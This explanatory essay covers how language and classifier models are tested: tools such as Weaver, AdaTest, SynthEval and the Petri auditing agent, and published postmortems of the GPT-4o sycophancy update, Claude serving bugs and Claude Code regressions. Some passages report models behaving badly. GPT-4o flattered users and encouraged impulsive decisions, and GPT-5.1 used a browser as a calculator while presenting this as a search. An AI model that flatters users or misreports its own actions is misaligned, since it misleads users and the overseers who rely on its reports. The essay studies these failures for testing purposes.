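*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presents Weaver, a tool designed to help people consider a wider range of topics before they write tests. The tester enters a subject, such as "climate change", and a language model answers 25 standard questions about it, such as what types there are and what motivates it. The model then answers the same questions about each resulting concept. Weaver first shows ten concepts, to avoid overwhelming the tester. It chooses them by a weighted sum of how much they differ from each other and how often they are likely to come up in connection with the subject.

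Twenty graduate students each tested whether ChatGPT could identify a writer's position on feminism and on climate change, using Weaver for one subject but not the other. They had AdaTest's suggestions both times. They spent 25 minutes testing and five minutes listing concepts worth testing in future. With Weaver they identified 57.6% more concepts, but they found about 11 failing tests either way.

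Yang and colleagues expect Weaver to help users find more failures in longer sessions, because people without it would run out of ideas. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. In its 25-minute sessions, participants may have been limited by the time needed to write and check tests, and they could find failures without leaving familiar topics. The list in the CheckList study more than doubled the number of notable bugs participants found, but they had up to two hours and no language model to suggest tests.

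### Grouping errors automatically

Slice discovery tools are designed to find a model's weak areas without anyone having to suspect them first. A slice is a subset of the data with something in common, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. The tools run the model on labelled data, represent each example's content as numbers, and group similar examples on which the model makes many errors. A person then looks at each group and describes what its members share. The tester does not have to think of snow beforehand, but somebody must have collected and labelled photographs with snow in them.

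Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people's descriptions were correct. They showed 15 people a total of 40 slices from two such tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and for comparison showed them random samples of the model's errors. The model detected objects in everyday photographs. Each participant wrote hypotheses about where it did badly. To check a hypothesis, the researchers found up to 40 images that matched the description and estimated

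gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on matching images

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap exceeded a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points.

People were more likely to form correct hypotheses from the tools' slices than from random errors, but they were still sometimes wrong. The number of images in a slice that fitted a description did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Different people often described the same slice differently.

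Suppose a slice contains 20 stop signs, 18 of them in snow, and the model missed most of the 20. "Stop signs in snow" describes the slice well but may not explain the failures. The model may detect most other stop signs in snow, and may have missed these because they were far away. The slice can't show this, because the tool selected it for its errors. A company that accepted the description could collect many more images of stop signs in snow and see little improvement. Johnson and colleagues could catch such mistakes because they checked each hypothesis on a fresh sample, which could include images that the model handled correctly. The AdaTest++ testers who discarded passing tests could not check their hypotheses this way.

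### Who writes the tests

A test designer can also interview people who have already seen the failures. HateCheck based its choice of functions on such interviews and on past research. One function covers posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. People who deal with such posts at work are likely to know that automatic filters remove them, but a programmer might never think of the problem.

An experiment by Ribeiro and Lundberg suggests that this kind of knowledge is hard to imitate. They recruited 24 Americans with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, to test Perspective, a toxicity classifier used to moderate online comments. The participants tried to write acceptable political statements that Perspective would misclassify as toxic, once for their own side and once while pretending to belong to the other. They found about ten times as many failures per minute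 with AdaTest as when they wrote every test themselves. They always used AdaTest second, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain at most a 2.5-fold increase.

Six other people then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements attributed to their own side. They accepted statements twice as often when the writer really belonged to that side. AdaTest made people faster, but it did not teach them what their political opponents would say.

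People who work from the same list of capabilities can still write very different tests. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (2021), Bhatt, Jain and colleagues used CheckList to test an offensive-content detector at Microsoft. They wrote guidelines defining the capabilities to test, and five people with graduate-level knowledge of the field independently wrote 18 to 25 templates each. The detector's overall failure rate ranged from 20.1% on one person's tests to 38.0% on another's. The table shows its failure rate by capability on the tests written by three of the five people.

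| Capability | First writer | Second writer | Third writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory descriptions | 38.7 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Negation | 38.8 | 2.6 | 18.3 |
| Calls for violence | 18.7 | 0.2 | 21.0 |
| Unsafe content, such as suicide methods | 6.0 | 28.3 | No templates |

A developer with only the second writer's tests would conclude that the detector handled calls for violence almost perfectly, but it missed about one in five of those in the third writer's tests. Retraining the detector on the first writer's examples reduced its failures on the other writers' tests, but it still failed between 5.7% and 18.8% of them.

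Bhatt and colleagues describe several practical obstacles. Writing five to seven templates took about an hour, and a full set took between half a day and two days. The people writing the templates disagreed about what was offensive despite the guidelines. Without immediate feedback from the detector, they found it hard to know which templates were good. They also had no obvious point at which to stop. Testing in another language would require a fluent speaker.

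The writers were asked only for offensive examples, partly because harmless text follows no pattern that would fit a template. A detector that flagged every sentence would therefore have passed the whole suite, although Bhatt and colleagues had a separate benchmark that could reveal this problem.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers also change their minds about what a correct output is. Rastogi and colleagues added a "not sure" option to AdaTest because earlier research had shown that people's understanding of a category develops as they label examples. Testers of the question-answering bot marked about 13% of their saved tests "not sure". In one, the bot recommended an iPhone over an Android phone for its features. The instructions defined a failure as an answer that was very likely false, which doesn't cover whether a bot should express such a preference.

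In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found the same problem among people writing criteria for automatic judges. They needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but settled on those criteria only while grading. An oracle written before testing may therefore miss failures that its author would recognise on seeing them. When the criteria change, the tester has to review earlier verdicts, or the pass rate will mix two standards.

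### Tests that models write

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tried to automate more of this work in *SYNTHEVAL* by using a language model, LLaMA 2, to find sentences that confuse smaller classifiers. For each task, LLaMA 2 wrote 100,000 sentences, each starting from a few words taken from existing data. LLaMA 2 and the classifier then labelled every sentence. People looked for patterns in the 10,000 sentences on which the two models' probabilities differed most, wrote templates to reproduce those patterns, and measured how often the classifier failed.

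This process produced 12 patterns for sentiment and eight for toxic language. One sentiment classifier correctly classified 92.4% of a standard benchmark but only 10.2% of examples such as "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." For CheckList, people had to think of a similar pattern, whereas here it emerged from the disagreements. Both sentiment classifiers also misclassified every sentence that called something "a perfect little atrocity".

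The generator, LLaMA 2, sometimes ended sentences with strings of meaningless characters, and this led to a test. When Zhao and colleagues added 60 to 70 such characters to toxic sentences, two toxicity detectors recognised fewer than 6% of the sentences as toxic. Adding only ten characters had much less effect.

People still had to recognise the patterns. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the classifiers struggled with irony and similes, but could not express either as a template. They acknowledge that they may have missed other patterns. They did not compare their results with those of testers working without the tool.

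*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) automates the writing of templates as well. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3 writes a description of a sentence structure, templates that fit it, words for the slots and the expected label. Other models check the labels. The software then expands the test suite by swapping in related words, mentioning personal attributes such as religion, and adding typos and adversarial changes.

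Xing and colleagues conclude that model-written templates find more errors than people's do, but this depends on the generator. On each of two tasks, only one of the three generators' templates found more errors than people's. Before expansion, four small sentiment classifiers failed an average of 16.0% of tests from people's templates, compared with 28.0% from templates written entirely by Llama 3, 15.3% from GPT-4's and 11.6% from Claude's. On judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, the failure rates were 17.8% for people's templates, 26.6% for GPT-4's, 15.2% for Llama's and 13.9% for Claude's.

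Automated auditing agents can hold conversations with the model they test. In Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, a person writes a short description of a situation or behaviour to investigate. An auditor model then invents a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. If one approach reveals nothing useful, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception, so people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

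Petri's search resembles AdaTest's loop, except that the auditor chooses the next step. Unlike a single-sentence template, it can reach failures that appear only after many exchanges. But people still write the starting instructions and the list of behaviours to score, so a transcript could contain a failure that nobody asked the judge to look for.

### Whether models share blind spots

One objection to model-written tests is that the generator may share the tested model's weaknesses, and so never write tests that would expose them. How serious this is depends on whether a model only writes the input or also judges the output.

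In Rastogi and colleagues' question-answering task, GPT-3 generated test questions and was also the model being tested. People found an average of 19.6 failures each, and about 64% came from questions that GPT-3 had generated. A model can evidently write questions that it cannot answer. But people decided which answers were wrong, and GPT-3 might have accepted many of its own mistakes if it had done the judging.

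Sharing weaknesses with the generator is a bigger problem in SynthEval, because it ranks sentences by how much LLaMA 2 and the classifier disagree. If both make the same mistake with similar confidence, the sentence falls near the bottom of the ranking and nobody reads it. There could be many such sentences, since LLaMA 2 was right on 93.0% of the sentiment benchmark, only slightly more than the better classifier's 92.4%.

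AutoTestForge's label check can remove evidence of shared failures too. Five models vote on each test. If they all agree with the expected label, the software discards the test as too easy. If fewer than three agree, it treats the test as faulty and has another model rewrite it. The software therefore can't distinguish a correct test that most of the voters fail from a test with the wrong label. Discarding tests that every voter passes also raises the failure rate among the rest, which makes comparisons with ordinary benchmarks misleading.

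Xing and colleagues also ran the expanded suites on four larger language models. The table shows the percentage of tests that each model failed.

| Model tested | Sentiment, human templates | Sentiment, model-written templates | Similarity, human templates | Similarity, model-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.5 | 14.3 | 28.3 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 24.6 | 19.1 | 34.1 |
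| Llama 3 70B | 31.5 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.0 | 29.6 | 57.2 | 40.9 |

They suggest that people's templates are harder for language models because model-written ones stay closer to the patterns in training data. The sentiment results fit this explanation, but on similarity the model-written templates produced more failures in three of the four models. Much of the difference in the sentiment results comes from the expansion. Before the expansion, GPT-4o failed only 2.2% of tests from people's templates and 10.9% of tests from model-written ones. The expansion can also change what a sentence means, for example by replacing "delicious" with "acceptable", so some apparent failures may come from faulty tests.

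The objection therefore partly holds for model judges, but the evidence that models write worse tests than people is mixed. The failures a generator can find also depend on feedback from the model under test. The team that built the task detector had already used GPT-3 to write examples, but missed failures that AdaTest found using the same version of GPT-3. Current models are far more capable than any of these generators and might be better at both judging and writing tests.

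Yang and colleagues checked the concepts that Weaver generated automatically against lists that people had produced for four tasks, which averaged 144 concepts each. Weaver's concepts covered 91% of them. It tended to miss very specific ideas and combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries, even when it had generated each part separately. The comparison shows that a language model can reproduce most of what a group of people would think to test, but not how many important concepts were missing from both lists.

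## Failures that passed pre-release tests

The testers in those studies worked for minutes or hours, usually with one tool. AI companies combine several kinds of test, sometimes over weeks, and some failures still reach users. OpenAI has published a detailed account of one such failure, which involved an update to GPT-4o. Anthropic has published two such accounts, one about the servers that run its Claude models and one about its programming tool, Claude Code.

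### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. It flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

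OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual checks. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations mostly cover malicious users, but also high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experts chat with the model to get a feel for it, which staff call a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and looks at their ratings and how much they use it.

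The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked it. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was particularly weak here because its oracle was user approval. People often enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model can score better. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

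Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, the team had noticed the problem before release but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

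Users complained immediately. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, from late March, and finished about 24 hours later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. A milder form of the failure had therefore been in use for about a month before the April update made it obvious.

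OpenAI already had the idea of testing for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its rival Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what such a test would have shown if the company had run it.

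OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a fixed sycophancy test on which the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor scored 0.052, a fall of 64% (lower is better). In random samples of real responses, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. This suggests that a fixed test can track sycophancy in use reasonably well. However, the card gives no score for the withdrawn update, so it remains unclear whether the update would have scored noticeably worse than the version before it.

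OpenAI was cautious about the cause. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, of May 2, gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams "discovered the culprit" in the weight given to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new signal.

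### The Claude infrastructure bugs of 2025

In August and September 2025, many Claude users received worse answers, although Anthropic had not changed the models' weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

From August 5, routing software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

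A faulty server setting on August 25 gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug affected how the software chose tokens. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related error happened to hide this bug. In late August, its engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying error and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the results also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on.

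Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups of users. Its evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the model writes a stray character into a program and removes it after getting an error message, a user watching it work will see the mistake, but a benchmark that checks only the finished program will record a pass.

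Anthropic also wrote that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. As a rough illustration, suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, so that the expected score falls to 79.36%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Engineers would need about 62,000 independent questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. At the peak rate of 16%, the score would fall by 12.8 points, which 1,000 questions would easily reveal, but only if the test requests took the same route as users' requests. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

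Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect the rise with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited their access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic fixed the routing 30 days after the bug appeared, on September 4.

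### The Claude Code problems of 2026

Claude Code lets a Claude model edit and run a programmer's code over many steps. Users complained of a decline in quality from early March 2026. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes in the software and settings around the models. People who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

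On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence. It reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one in an internal version and one in most command-line sessions, also helped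 hide the bug. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two Claude models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. A reviewer can find such a bug by reading the code, whereas someone who tests only the product has to think of leaving a session idle for an hour.

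On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between the model's actions to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

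The size of that evaluation matters, but Anthropic's account does not give it. If engineers run 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models.

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the prompt change followed six days after Anthropic fixed the deletion bug. Because each change affected different users at different times, together they looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. Early in April, a user who had kept logs from before the decline posted a detailed analysis of them. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the discussion site Hacker News, pointing to the lower default effort and to an earlier change that let the model decide how long to think. The user answered that the decline persisted with effort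 at its maximum and the other change switched off, and blamed a hidden limit on subscribers that varied with demand. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Neither Cherny's explanation nor the user's included the deletion bug, which was active at the time. The logs helped locate a change in behaviour but were compatible with several causes.

Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that the company gave the lower default as its explanation. Anthropic published a fuller explanation nine days later. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that users felt the company had initially blamed them for the problems. A security firm had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This figure can't be compared with the 3% because the firm combined defects, security issues and completion rates, and did not isolate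 the effect of the prompt change.

### Missing tests, insensitive tests and ignored signals

A fault can pass testing because no test examines the relevant behaviour, because the tests cannot distinguish it from ordinary variation, or because people see a warning and proceed anyway. The table shows which of these reasons apply to each of the seven faults. The last column gives the number of days from release to the first fix or the start of a rollback.

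| Fault | Main reason it passed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Missing test, and experts' warnings overruled | 4 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | Insensitive tests | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters and syntax errors | Missing test | 8 |
| Claude: wrong choice of tokens | Insensitive tests | 9 |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Measured decline judged acceptable | 34 |
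| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Missing test of resumed sessions | 15 |
| Claude Code: limits on length | Test suite too narrow | 4 |

The stray characters are the clearest example of a failure that testers had to suspect before they could test for it. A program that looks for Thai letters in answers to English questions is easy to write, and Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters after the incident. Sycophancy is a less clear example because several people at OpenAI had thought of it. Their concern was of little use because nobody had turned it into a test that could delay a release.

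The deleted reasoning and the faulty choice of tokens illustrate the limit on coverage. Testers usually measure coverage by counting prompts, but a deployed model's behaviour also depends on how long a session has been idle, which server receives the request and what other requests are in the batch. A test suite could therefore include a prompt that later fails in use and still pass, because the test ran under different conditions. Insensitive tests also limit coverage, because they may sample the right behaviour too few times to reveal a fault that affects one request in 125.

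Ignoring a warning is a failure of judgement more than of testing, and it is easy to condemn in hindsight. OpenAI now says that it will block releases based on qualitative warnings, even when A/B results look good. Whether this is a good policy depends partly on how often expert testers feel that something is off about a harmless update, and OpenAI's account does not include this rate. If they feel this about every update, the warning in April carried little information.

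### From a fix to a cause

OpenAI could stop the worst of the sycophancy without knowing its cause, because restoring an earlier model undid every change in the update. Finding which change was responsible is harder. Testing every combination of just three candidate changes requires eight versions of the model, each with its own training run.

A line of a system prompt is much easier to test, since engineers can delete it and rerun the evaluations on the same model. But removing one line at a time can miss a cause. If either of two instructions alone makes the model's answers too short, deleting just one of them will make no difference. Anthropic says the length limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes".

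Records of training can make diagnosis easier. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models began to mention goblins and similar creatures far too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company checked the model's verbal habits after complaints about an overfamiliar tone, and that a researcher who had noticed the creatures asked to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. Investigators later found that a personality option called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

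Mentions of goblins and gremlins were concentrated in responses from the Nerdy personality, but its instructions could have explained this without any fault in training. Investigators compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with the creatures higher. Mentions also rose during training at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the personality OpenAI had rewarded for it. An outside tester could have found the concentration in Nerdy responses, but not the faulty reward.

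### How often failures get through

These cases prove that serious faults can pass several layers of testing. They do not show how often this happens. If developers catch *C* problems before release and miss *M*, the proportion missed is

*M* / (*M* + *C*)

The seven faults above count towards *M*, but developers seldom report the faults their tests caught, which make up *C*. The tests missed half of all faults if they caught seven comparable ones in the same period, but about 1% if they caught 700.

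*M* is also incomplete because it leaves out failures that nobody noticed or that no company chose to explain. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 account that it does not typically share so much technical detail, but made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Published cases therefore probably over-represent failures that many users noticed and found annoying. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice in the same confident tone as before would produce fewer complaints. The detection times in the table are similarly biased because they include only failures that somebody eventually detected.

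Some developers describe failures they found before a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access. Failures during testing can also become public because they affect outsiders, as when AI agents in cybersecurity evaluations attacked real systems in 2026. Neither kind of report gives a total for *C*.

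OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) comes closest to a systematic count of failures that pre-release tests missed. The method takes recent conversations with an older model, removes its last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then check the replacements for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. For 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times larger.

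OpenAI identified only one new kind of misalignment in this traffic: GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI later applied its audit to this model and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release. Only one new failure over several releases is encouraging, but there is no matching count of the problems caught before release. The habit of mentioning goblins also spread with GPT-5.1, but it is not in the total because the audit covered misalignment and not odd habits of speech. The total also depends on what the graders could recognise, since some kinds of misbehaviour show up only in the model's written reasoning.

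OpenAI estimates that the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A popular service could still have hundreds of such failures a day.

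## Experiments on failures with several possible causes

Researchers who study smaller models can test rival explanations for a failed test by retraining the model, an experiment that OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o's sycophancy did not include. They work out what each explanation predicts, then change the training data, the random seed or the prompt and see which prediction holds.

### Models that ignored word order

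A well-studied example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". By 2019, several models scored well on held-out sentence pairs from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that the models were using a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This shortcut gives the right answer for the example above, but the wrong one if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

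Training on MNLI would encourage this shortcut. Among the training pairs with overlapping words, 2,158 supported it and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle those 133 by learning a separate rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues built a test suite called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models, including BERT, were nearly always right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on simple swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

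These results show where the models fail, but they fit more than one cause. The models might be unable to represent who did what to whom, or MNLI might contain too few examples to show that this matters. One of the four models discards word order by design, so no training could teach it to recognise a swap. BERT does receive word order, and it had done well on other tests that require finding a sentence's subject. McCoy and colleagues therefore thought the training data were largely to blame.

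After 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates were added to the training data, the models generally did very well on HANS, though the model that ignores word order still failed where order mattered. BERT could evidently learn to pass the test, but it might have learned only the templates. In another experiment, the added data included passive examples where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but none where it does. BERT then got every passive example wrong when the second sentence did follow.

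### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, derived a prediction from each explanation. BERT learns from a large amount of general text before fine-tuning on MNLI. If it doesn't learn the necessary information about syntax from that text, it has to learn each sentence structure separately, and examples of one structure should barely improve its answers on others. If BERT has the information but MNLI doesn't train it to use that information, a few examples of one structure should improve its answers on many.

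The researchers swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI. One new pair was "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labelled "does not follow". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to a training set of several hundred thousand, and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each number of added pairs. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on HANS pairs where the shortcut fails.

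| Structure, with an example of a pair that does not follow | Without added swaps | With added swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Swap: "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | 19 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase: "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 41 | 89 |
| Relative clause: "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." / "The banker called the tourists." | 33 | 83 |
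| Passive: "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 1 | 13 |
| All pairs of this type | 28 | 73 |

The added pairs contained only swaps, but accuracy also rose sharply on prepositional phrases and relative clauses. This supports the view that BERT had information about syntax but was not using it. Accuracy on passives, however, stayed far below 50%, and adding passive sentences to the training data left it at 1%, so BERT may have lacked the information it needed for them. A single HANS score therefore combined failures that probably had different causes.

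The rise from 28% to 73% overstates how much BERT learned. A model can improve on these pairs just by answering "does not follow" more often whenever the words overlap. Accuracy did fall on pairs where the shortcut is right. Before the additions, BERT averaged 96% on those pairs and 28% on the others, or 62% overall. Afterwards, the best model's accuracy was similar on both. If that means about 73% on each, overall accuracy rose by 11 points, not 45.

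### Inoculation by fine-tuning

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) had already proposed a general procedure for finding out why a model fails a challenge set, meaning a test suite designed to expose a weakness. The tester trains the model further on a small number of examples from the challenge set, then measures its accuracy on new examples from that set and on the original test set. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes.

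| After the extra training | What Liu and colleagues infer | Challenge sets with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score rises to about the original score, which does not fall | The original training data lacked variety | Irrelevant phrases added to sentences |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a more basic weakness | Misspellings; very long first sentences |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because they contain different giveaway patterns | Numerical reasoning; reading comprehension with a misleading extra sentence |

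The numerical set shows why the last outcome matters. One model, ESIM, closed the whole gap between its two scores after training on just 100 examples. That is too few to learn arithmetic from, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the test set. About 35% of its examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of these had the same correct label. Three simple rules could get more than 80% of the set right, so the models that failed this test could have passed it without any numerical reasoning.

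Similarly, a reading comprehension model closed more than 60% of the gap after 400 examples, but its score on the original test fell by about 7%. The misleading sentence always came at the end of the passage, so the model could learn to ignore the last sentence.

The first outcome in the table is harder to interpret than it looks. One challenge set added "and true is true" to sentences to reduce their word overlap. ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap after 100 examples, but it could have done this just by learning to ignore the phrase, while still relying on word overlap everywhere else. Min and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on structures they had not added to the training data.

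When neither score changes, a model might still improve with more examples, so Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples. They also built a version of ESIM that reads individual letters, but misspellings remained just as hard for it. This makes it less likely that the failure came only from how ESIM represents words.

Later experiments have also produced the ambiguous third outcome. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), researchers gave RoBERTa 100 to 300 altered examples of reasoning about tables. The model improved on the altered examples but got worse on the original tests.

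### Equal scores from different models

These experiments treat BERT as one model with one set of abilities. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which outputs the answer.

On ordinary MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on swaps, from 4% to 76% on prepositional phrases and from 9% to 67% on relative clauses. A developer choosing among these models by MNLI score could not have predicted how well they would do on HANS.

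The spread across the 100 models is far too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences. HANS has 1,000 swaps, so for a model with the average score of 19%, that choice would typically move the score by about 1.2 points. The standard deviation across the models was 17 points. Small differences on ordinary tests are more likely to come from the choice of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the same size of BERT on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rates was 0.80 points, but it was estimated to be only 0.21 points for an unlimited test set.

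BERT's score of 0% on swaps in the original HANS study came from one model, and another run might have scored 60%. Min and colleagues therefore needed 15 runs for each number of added pairs. With only one run before adding pairs and one after, a large improvement could have come from the random numbers alone.

Researchers with white-box access have since found an internal difference between the 100 models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes earlier work that used HANS scores to divide them into models that used syntax and models that mostly ignored word order. The two groups' weights lie in separate regions, and models with weights between those regions perform worse.

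*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites such results to argue that behavioural evaluation cannot show whether a model uses robust features or brittle shortcuts. That is true of the MNLI scores, but HANS, another behavioural test, separated the models without anyone looking inside them, although devising it was the harder problem.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem a general name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Which model it produces depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that determines all the random choices in training).

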